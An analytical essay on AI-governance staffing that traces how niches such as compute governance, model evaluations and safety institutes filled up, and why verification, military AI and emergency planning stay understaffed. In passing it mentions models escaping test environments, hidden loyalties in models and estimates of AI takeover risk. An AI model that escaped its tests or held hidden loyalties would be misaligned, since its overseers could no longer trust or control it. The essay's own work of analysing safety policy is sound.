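
People in 2026 are badly placed to write property law for space or decide what digital minds deserve. If AI advisers will soon understand law, economics and philosophy much better than we do, it may be sensible to focus on making them trustworthy and leave these questions to them. Premature rules could also be hard to remove once companies and governments depend on them.

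MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but argue that others will arrive before it does and that some solutions are only feasible beforehand. One of their examples is an agreement to share power. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of dominating the other after an intelligence explosion. Both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a 50% chance of getting them all. Once one country is clearly ahead, it would gain nothing by giving up half, and advice from a superintelligence wouldn't change that.

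An adviser may also have an interest in the decision. If the best AI adviser belongs to the company whose research a minister may have to slow down, the minister needs a second adviser and people who can check both. A regulator who wants to know in 2028 whether research has accelerated will need figures from 2026 and 2027, and no adviser can recover those figures if companies never took the measurements.

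The details of space property and digital rights can therefore probably wait, as long as nobody makes permanent claims in space or deletes the systems in the meantime. Reporting rules and the authority to order a slowdown are more urgent, because officials would need both while still finding out whether they could trust the advisers.

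## Which niches once called neglected have since filled up?

Governance of an intelligence explosion is a fairly recent addition to the lists of gaps. Some lists date from around 2020, long enough ago to check what happened to the problems on them.

A niche counts as filled here if it meets three conditions. At least three organisations with separate budgets must each employ two or more people on it full-time. A newcomer must be able to get a job in it that outlasts a fellowship or a single grant. And a decision-maker, such as a regulator or an AI developer, must use the results. A niche can meet all three conditions and still need more staff.

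### The old lists

In about 2020, Allan Dafoe called AI governance as a whole new and relatively neglected. He was right that few people worked on it. In a June 2023 podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, the 80,000 Hours host guessed that the field had contained "at best dozens" of people a couple of years earlier, and gave 30 as an example. The 2025 headcount found about 500 people doing non-technical work. GovAI alone ended that year with 40 full-time staff, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. The field as a whole has clearly filled up, but international control of AI, one of the subproblems Dafoe considered most important, still has very few people working on verification.

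In about 2021, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave a more specific list of five AI topics that needed more attention. He gave it in a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AMA Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, and admitted that the topics closely matched his own research agenda.

| Topic on Baum's list | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
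| How near-term rules affect long-term outcomes | Hard to count, since most governance researchers could claim to work on it |
| Specific policies that governments and companies could adopt | Filled, with state laws and an EU code to show for it |
| Corporate governance | Filled for company safety frameworks, less clear for boards and ownership |
| The ethics of what advanced AI should be designed to do | Hard to count, because developers make many of these choices internally |
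| Catastrophic risk from military AI | Not filled, on the public evidence |

Baum also argued that AI policies, once set, might stay largely intact for a long time, so people should influence them early. This was half right, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not outlast his presidency, but its compute threshold is now in three state laws.

The February 2024 list in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* is harder to judge because less than three years have passed. Its most popular idea for new organisations was to use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making, and many interviewees thought poor communication was the biggest problem facing AI safety. Nobody seems to have counted the staff working on either. Misuse, which the list suggested was getting too little attention, has gained at least one dedicated group, the threat-modelling team GovAI set up in 2025.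 Concentration of power, also on the list, still has perhaps a dozen people working on it full-time.

### Governing compute

Lennart Heim was a hardware engineer who thought AI was important but didn't see how he could help, since building better AI chips seemed likely to make things worse. Later he noticed how much AI progress depended on computing power, searched for work on the subject and found very little. He told 80,000 Hours that he first assumed he must be wrong, since so many clever people had ignored it. When he asked around, people told him, roughly, that he was welcome to do the work himself.

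In October 2021 Heim argued for compute governance as a subfield in a series of posts called *Transformative AI and Compute*. He complained that researchers lacked data on how much compute AI models used and had to build their own datasets to study the trends. The subject was still tiny the next summer. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Compute governance*, last edited in July 2022, recommended two posts as further reading, one of them Heim's. By August he was a research scholar at GovAI, where he and the head of policy answered a British government call for evidence (Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*). Less than two years later, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?*, a major report with 19 authors.

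The claim that nobody had been working on compute was true only of published work. Heim later learned that others had looked into it, but some got stuck and some went into government and stopped communicating with outsiders. The interviewer supposed that officials had been preparing the US export controls on AI chips for years before outside researchers took an interest.

Those controls, which began in October 2022, created a demand for people who understood chips, because a trade lawyer could not easily design them alone. Officials wanted to stop China from building AI supercomputers but leave gaming hardware unrestricted. A limit on a chip's raw performance would have covered many gaming chips immediately and, Heim thought, perhaps a MacBook within five years. So the controls also took into account how fast chips could exchange data, which matters when thousands of them work together. But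 people can still connect weaker chips, so the controls had to restrict individual chips even though the danger came from large groups of them.

Heim also discussed requiring a licence for the largest training runs. A government can't inspect a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to license the developer. Cloud companies could help enforce this because they already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. His example of a run worth checking used 5,000 chips for six months. At the 4 × 10^14 operations per second assumed earlier for one chip, that is about 3 × 10^25 operations. A run at the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws would take about 16,000 such chips for six months. None of those laws requires a licence, which would be the strongest use of a compute threshold.

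Compute governance has filled up. People at GovAI, RAND, MIRI and an Oxford group have worked on it, and both the US Commerce Department and state legislatures use compute in their rules. The size of the niche is harder to judge because nobody has published a headcount. Hardware work is also less advanced. According to BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?*, nobody has yet tested at scale the chip features that could stop a forbidden training run, and most existing measures aim to help domestic industry or keep chips from adversaries. Someone who wants to prevent loss of control may therefore find many colleagues in compute policy but few working on the same problem.

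### Testing models and writing company frameworks

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen. They developed alongside company safety frameworks because the frameworks depend on test results, and those results have little effect unless somebody has promised to act on them.

In about 2021, Baum described corporate governance as an easy opportunity that had received relatively little attention, especially from people worried about long-term catastrophe. He had just written about it with Jonas Schuett of the Legal Priorities Project. Schuett, now Jonas Freund, has since filled part of that gap. He leads the risk management team at GovAI, which studies how companies should design their frameworks and how outsiders could check whether companies follow them.

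Early evaluation work involved very few people. A small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and became the separate organisation METR later that year. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, other developers promised to write their own. The EU and several American states have since turned parts of this practice into law.

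GovAI reports a growing number of requests for help from companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and it expected much of its risk management work in 2026 to be about compliance with the new laws in California, New York and the EU.

In one of its reports, Luca Righetti asked how a test of a model's biological knowledge translates into a risk of terrorism. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimated that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave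 similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. A company can use such a calculation to decide which test score should trigger stronger safeguards, although the answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs.

AI governance also has a recognisable career path. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in the field a year after finishing, and recent ones have gone to Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fellowship more than doubled in 2025, from about 36 people to 81 (the source report gives 74 on another page), but applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000, so there were still more than 200 for each place. Most applicants probably aren't ready to do the work, but a general lack of interest is no longer the problem.

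This is the clearest case of a filled niche, although the largest staff count is unknown because companies don't publish how many people they employ to run these tests. It has also created a new gap, a shortage of independent auditors for the Illinois law.

### Government safety institutes

Neither Dafoe nor Baum asked for a government safety institute. The closest thing in the older material is the complaint that governments lacked technical staff. Heim was still making that complaint in June 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted people who understood AI chips to be in the US government "right now, immediately".

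A few months later, around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain announced its AI safety institute. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the United States created one the same year. Both governments had decided they needed to test frontier models themselves, and their funding created jobs that nonprofits could not have paid for.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply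 a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The staff numbers are much less certain. The 2025 headcount of the field leaves only 35 FTEs for the British and American institutes together. If the British institute had three-quarters of them, its budget would be more than $3 million per person, which seems too high even with the cost of computers and research grants. The headcount probably missed many of the British staff or counted only some of their work.

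The British institute's findings reach people who can act on them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on new models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The institute can't stop a release, but developers do use its tests. Together with the work of the European AI Office and institutes in other countries, this means government testing meets the criterion for a filled niche.

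The American centre was a more convincing example of a filled niche in 2024 than it is now. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which officials said reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its daily work has changed less than the new names suggest. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent, says it has kept many of the same functions under both administrations. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its basic budget has also stayed the same, at $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years.

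The centre has lost influence and stability. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the centre seems to have tested one of them days beforehand, but Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on the decision and that business leaders and the president's closest advisers mattered more. The White House removed one director in April, the next resigned within months, and the head of the parent agency is now filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

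Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field, so Transformer has some reason to want a stronger centre. But the missing publications and the vacant directorship are easy to check. The career path also looks weak. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, was still the American centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026, but by September he had announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

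A bill before Congress would put the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. FedScoop reported that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told a House hearing the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. More money would help the centre recruit people who can test frontier models, since they can easily earn more in industry, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on their findings.

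### Military AI

Baum's list included catastrophic risk from military AI as well as corporate governance, and Dafoe had already described how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Many people work on military AI in general, including those who buy it and those who study autonomous weapons under the laws of war. The niche is narrower, covering questions such as whether an AI warning system could start a nuclear war by mistake and what two rival armies could agree on to prevent it.

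Progress has been slow, at least in public. About five years after Baum's list, GovAI included governments' use of AI, including for military purposes, among the areas it hoped to expand into during 2026. The neighbouring field of nuclear security was getting almost nothing from the EA community in early 2024, and perhaps $30 million from philanthropy altogether, according to *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*.

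The niche fails the test on teams and careers. Governments would be the natural users of its research, and American and Chinese leaders have discussed human control of military decisions twice since 2024, but it is unclear whose research they relied on. Defence ministries may also employ specialists whom outsiders cannot count, so the judgement that the niche is not filled covers only public work.

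Headcount may be a poor measure of whether a niche has filled up. Asked where fewer than ten people could make the most difference, Baum chose nuclear weapons, because the American president has sole authority to order their use. Five advisers whom the president trusts could matter more than 50 researchers who have never met a president. Baum added that most work on nuclear weapons policy benefits from advanced training in both international security and global catastrophic risk, though people without it still have some opportunities.

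### Did the lists bring people in?

One possible explanation for why these niches filled up is that people read that a problem was neglected and went to work on it. Freund's story fits this, and Heim's fits quite well, except that he found the gap himself. Another is that ChatGPT, governments and AI companies would have brought in most of these people regardless of which problems anyone had listed as neglected.

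There is good evidence for the second account. GovAI (2023), in a letter it co-signed on British compute policy, observed that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing had captured public attention more than any previous advance in AI. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* attributes the growth in AI safety partly to newcomers who arrived after AI became more prominent, and the rest to existing groups moving their effort, as when the research organisation Rethink Priorities started an AI policy think tank. Lists of gaps, the news, or both may have influenced those moves.

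Baum recommended corporate governance and military AI in the same list, but only corporate governance filled up. Developers needed safety frameworks and legislators later required them, whereas no army publicly asked for researchers on catastrophic risk. Government institutes also filled up, though they were on neither early list. Two or three cases are too few to establish why niches fill up, and military work is harder to enter for other reasons, but they suggest that having someone who will pay for the work matters more than a recommendation.

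The lists may still have affected who was ready. Heim began before ChatGPT and the American export controls, so GovAI already had someone who understood chips when governments wanted advice. If, for example, early calls brought three people into a niche in 2021 and outside demand brought in another 57 by 2026, the calls would account for only 5% of the staff. But those three might have written the definitions everyone else used and trained some of the newcomers. Nobody has interviewed enough people to say how often this happened, and people who answered a call without success seldom appear on podcasts.

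Growth also fills some gaps by chance. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out how unlikely it was that one of 30 people would have both a background in computing hardware and the energy to start a new research agenda. If one person in 100 had both, a field of 30 would have a 26% chance of including at least one, and a field of 500 would have a 99% chance. A rarer combination, such as expertise in both nuclear command and frontier AI, might occur in one person in 1,000. Even a field of 500 would then have only a 39% chance of including anyone suitable, so a funder who wanted that work done would have to search for someone.

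## Why do some problems stay unstaffed?

Regulators and AI companies wanted help with compute rules and safety frameworks, and those niches filled. Other niches may be empty because nobody is offering jobs in them. This is one of eight explanations that people in the field give. Only the explanation about money is backed by public totals. Partial counts support the explanations about lobbying and training, and the other five rest mainly on what insiders have noticed.

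### No client yet

An engineer can't sell a monitoring device to a treaty inspectorate that doesn't exist, and governments have little reason to set one up before they have a treaty. Cankaya calls verification an "orphaned problem", meaning that influential people can notice it without anyone taking charge of it.

One way around this is to find a customer who wants the same equipment for another reason. A bank that pays for a frontier model may want proof that the seller didn't run a cheaper one, and Cankaya hopes commercial uses like this will prepare the supply chain for treaty equipment. A tool already exists for checking companies that sell access to the Chinese model Kimi, but customers must be able to run Kimi themselves to compare the outputs. A government can also create demand for the work by opening jobs, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute, whose tests developers now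 use.

A missing client doesn't explain the shortage of people for the US–China incident channel, since both governments could hire for it tomorrow.

### A few large funders

Work without a government or corporate client usually depends on donors. These figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list from the funding platform Manifund, updated on 1 November. They cover technical research as well as governance.

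| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation, in Britain and Sweden | No figure | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 3% |
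| Seven others | 32 | 138 | 7% |

Coefficient's share was 72% in 2025. The shares are approximate because some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient funds another organisation on the list, and because the 2026 estimates keep changing. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed $350 million for Longview and $30 million for SFF.

The table also understates how much depends on one donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. The OpenAI Foundation, the new second-largest donor, may not help much with the seven niches, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and its work on AI resilience concentrates on biological and cyber defences, model safety and young people. If the Foundation is excluded, Coefficient's expected share is 62%.

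If a handful of funders take the same view of a project, a rejected applicant has few other places to try. This may explain why Mengesha and colleagues had to leave their study of emergency capabilities unfinished. It explains the shortage of go-betweens with China less well, because other funders have supported some of that work. The Packard Foundation, which isn't among the 13 funders in the bulletin, lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2025 and 2026 on its grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

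In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, writes that its main constraint is staff time rather than money, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient has a billion dollars to give this year and the equivalent of about 75 staff on AI, so it has to give away roughly $13 million per person. It approved $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. A two-person project on emergency duty desks might ask for $200,000, and giving out the same $10 million in grants of that size would mean investigating fifty projects, which would take far longer. Small niches can therefore go unfunded even when money is plentiful. This is only an inference from the incentives, since nobody has published the rejected applications needed to test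 it.

Manifund's remedy is regranting, which gives individuals a budget to hand out as they see fit. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 started the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient. However, Manifund chose this example while raising money for the programme, and Timaeus does technical research rather than governance work. A more relevant example is a $12,000 seed grant in April 2025 for an AI Governance Exchange focused on China, but Manifund lists no result for that grant.

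Larger proactive efforts are too new to judge. In September 2026 Coefficient, which is now looking for gaps itself, launched Project Tailwind to fund founders of new organisations with amounts from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The same month Jan Beckers, a German investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose stated subjects include verification and power concentration.

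### Limits on lobbying

American charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can do much more, but their donors get no tax deduction. For someone who pays tax at 37%, giving $10,000 to a charity therefore costs the same after tax as giving $6,300 to a 501(c)(4) group.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, urges donors to make that trade anyway. It reports that the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. That is a ratio of more than 320 to 1, though it compares a whole industry with a single organisation. Another post, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, lists at least two such groups as actively seeking funding, though a commenter believed a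 third group had enough for most of 2026.

The limits help explain why so few independent experts are available when several states debate AI bills at once. They can also make funders cautious. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

But donors who want to spend money on politics can do so. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which campaign in elections. Individuals have also given directly to the politicians who led work on New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Large funders sometimes pay for advocacy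 too. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants made under Coefficient's old name, includes $2.32 million for Global Shield's advocacy on catastrophic risks. American tax law also can't explain why no British department is responsible for planning for an AI emergency.

### Thousands of applicants and still no candidate

One estimate from April 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people counted in the whole field in 2025. If 80% stayed, as MATS reports for its earlier alumni, the field would more than double in a year. More likely, many fellows leave, some complete two fellowships, or the 2025 count was too low. The estimate rests on unpublished research, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

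Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes the surplus look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 30 places. Every programme accepts 3%, but 150 people, or 15%, get a place.

Some programmes still take fewer people than they have room for. One reason is that junior researchers need supervision. If a verification team's only senior engineer has ten hours a week for supervision and each newcomer needs five, she can take two, whether 20 people apply or 2,000. The team may have been advertising for a second senior engineer for months, but none of the junior applicants can do that job. Another reason is that reviewers with thousands of applications have only minutes for each, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Reviewers therefore probably reject some people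 who could have done the job.

The fellowships also lean towards research. Perhaps 15 to 20 of them prepare people for governance and policy, with some hundreds of graduates a year. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, with over 200 profiles from MATS and 11 from IAPS, a policy institute. The dataset includes only profiles that could be found, so the ratio of about 18 to 1 is a rough indication at best. Even a governance fellow may spend the three months on a paper. Participants in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* carry out a research project of their choice, which prepares them better for a think tank than for night shifts at an emergency desk.

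When the field was very small, Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, mainly supported talent pipelines and early research centres, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was reasonable because hardly anyone knew what to recommend at the time. The people who came through those programmes now run many of the organisations that hire and teach, and they may tend to pick people like themselves.

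A shortage of people with the right skills is a good explanation for the staffing gap in verification, where theorists are easier to find than people who can build and repair a device. It doesn't explain the gap in coup prevention well, because the fellowships produce many machine-learning researchers who could audit models for hidden loyalties, yet very few do.

Several organisations are trying to bring more people into the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by subject and expected experience so that rejected applicants can find a better match. Its policy column includes Horizon and TechCongress, which place people in Washington offices. MATS (2026) has added a third intake each year and a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Kairos, which began by supporting university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient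 to cover two years and doubled its staff in six months.

Those measure effort, but the result that matters here is how many graduates still work in an understaffed niche two or three years later. The former-fellows dataset does not settle even the question of general retention.

### Jobs that most applicants can't take

Suppose we want to staff the American end of the incident channel from a pool of 2,000 fellows. To use invented percentages, say 40% are US citizens, 5% of those speak professional Chinese, 30% of those have worked in government, and half of those could get a security clearance. That leaves six people, some of whom will prefer to stay in their current jobs.

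The rules on citizenship and clearance are public, but governments don't publish how many good candidates they had to turn away, so estimates of how many posts the rules leave empty rest on insiders' judgement. The rules convincingly explain the shortage of people in official work with China, but they explain little of the shortage in building verification prototypes, which a private workshop can do with engineers from almost anywhere.

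One remedy is to fund local organisations instead of trying to place foreigners in ministries. The Astralis Foundation does this in Asia and Europe, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The hub has since advertised for the verification lead mentioned earlier, which adds at least one job in Asia for someone who could never get an American security clearance.

### Unrewarded and risky work

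A list of data-centre managers' night-time phone numbers could save a day in an emergency, but no journal will publish it. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 officials, advisers and people from civil society and companies, all with roles covering AI or biotechnology. The head of one nonprofit said that scientists do relatively little on subjects such as biosafety policy because they are pursuing profit and tenure. This is plausible for emergency planning too. Career incentives seem a weaker explanation for the shortage of work on AI and coups, because coups are a good subject for an academic career. Political scientists have written plenty about them, but few have turned to AI.

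Prizes can reward work other than papers. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier AI companies. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks or an escape from a test environment. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, will give $5 million outright and another $5 million if others add $10 million. The prize was still open in November 2026.

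Fear also keeps people away from some subjects. Organisations worry about giving coup plotters ideas, and about looking foolish or extreme. The head of the French think tank CeSIA describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI. The submission named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading, and CeSIA declined to sign it.

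Donors can also be wary of controversy. SFF's administrators said in September 2026 that they did not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. They also admitted that some applications had gone unfunded because of a confused process, even though evaluators had recommended them. Their remedy is a panel of nine outside organisations that gives non-binding opinions on contested grants. The panel reviewed 30 to 35 proposals in 2026, but it is unclear whether it helped any of them get funded or just added another obstacle.

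These are individual accounts, and nobody has counted the projects that people abandoned out of caution. Fear also doesn't explain the shortage of hardware engineers well, since hardly anyone objects to a sensor that measures a chip's power supply.

### Between ministries

Nathan and Hyams conclude that governments often neglect catastrophic risks almost by accident, because officials have too little time and no one is clearly responsible for the subject. One interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs. Another said UN agencies respond to the day's news and compete with one another for budgets. A third said a health ministry will struggle to get money for "preparedness" because finance officials have no standard definition of the word and want to know the return.

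This explanation fits Britain's lack of a lead department for AI emergencies. It doesn't account for the gap in military AI, which is clearly the responsibility of defence ministries.

One interviewee's remedy was to persuade a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of one catastrophic risk, although the member neither understood the issue nor cared much about it. This is an example of what one person can do, but people whose similar attempts failed are less likely to tell researchers about them.

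### Is political will the real bottleneck?

CeSIA's head argues instead that governments already ignore good ideas, so more research won't help much. On this view, between 100 and 1,000 people will determine how seriously the world takes AI risk. A large majority of those who organise the summits or work at the UN, the OECD and the European Commission have supposedly never had a serious conversation about catastrophe.

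Part of the evidence is an estimate by CeSIA's head that at least a third of the policymakers CeSIA met at international forums lacked even the most basic awareness of the problem. The estimate is useful, but it comes from one advocate whose organisation exists to hold such conversations, and "at least a third" falls short of a large majority.

The essay also reports that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures are three years old and show who met the officials, but not what they discussed. It also reports that fewer than 1% of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue discussed extinction or anything similar, though a reader found that about 7% raised loss of control. The submissions show what organisations wrote, which may differ from what ministers know.

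By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, and the number was doubling every five and a half months. Growth will presumably slow long before the number includes all of Congress, which would take 21 months at that rate. Even so, a claim that politicians have never discussed a topic can quickly go out of date.

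Awareness may also achieve less than the essay suggests. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees were widely sceptical of existing arrangements for catastrophic risk, and blamed short-term incentives and competition between states. Nathan and Hyams compare this with climate change, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science and still don't act decisively. The study shows that people can understand a danger and still fail to act on it, but it can't show what ministers think today, because the sample was small, relied partly on trusted contacts and dates from 2019 and 2020.

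A willing government would also need workable measures and people to carry them out. Illinois legislators, for example, required audits that hardly anyone has experience of carrying out. CeSIA's head replies that basic verification methods are good enough to begin with. That is partly true of inspections done by hand, but there are far too few inspectors to do them.

The same difficulty affects an estimate that the essay uses to show how much political will could reduce risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. He has since raised the 7% to 19%. He assumes real enforcement in both the 7% and 19% estimates, so part of the benefit credited to political will depends on filling the verification niche.

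Building political will also takes staff. The essay cites a study of doorstep canvassing in which a ten-minute conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If ministers responded like householders and the effects added up, a shift of half a standard deviation would take about six conversations. For 1,000 people, that is 6,000 meetings, or 30 years for one advocate who manages 200 a year. A single person can sometimes do better. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together Canadian MPs from several parties and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, though hearings are still far from legislation.

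Which shortage matters more depends on the niche. Suppose success requires both a willing government and a workable plan with people to carry it out, and the chances of having them by 2029 are 20% and 10%. If those chances are independent, the chance of having both is 2%. Doubling either one raises it to 4%, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to double. For DNA screening, advocacy is the obvious choice because the plan has been ready for years. For verification, a few dozen engineers could probably double the chance of having working equipment.
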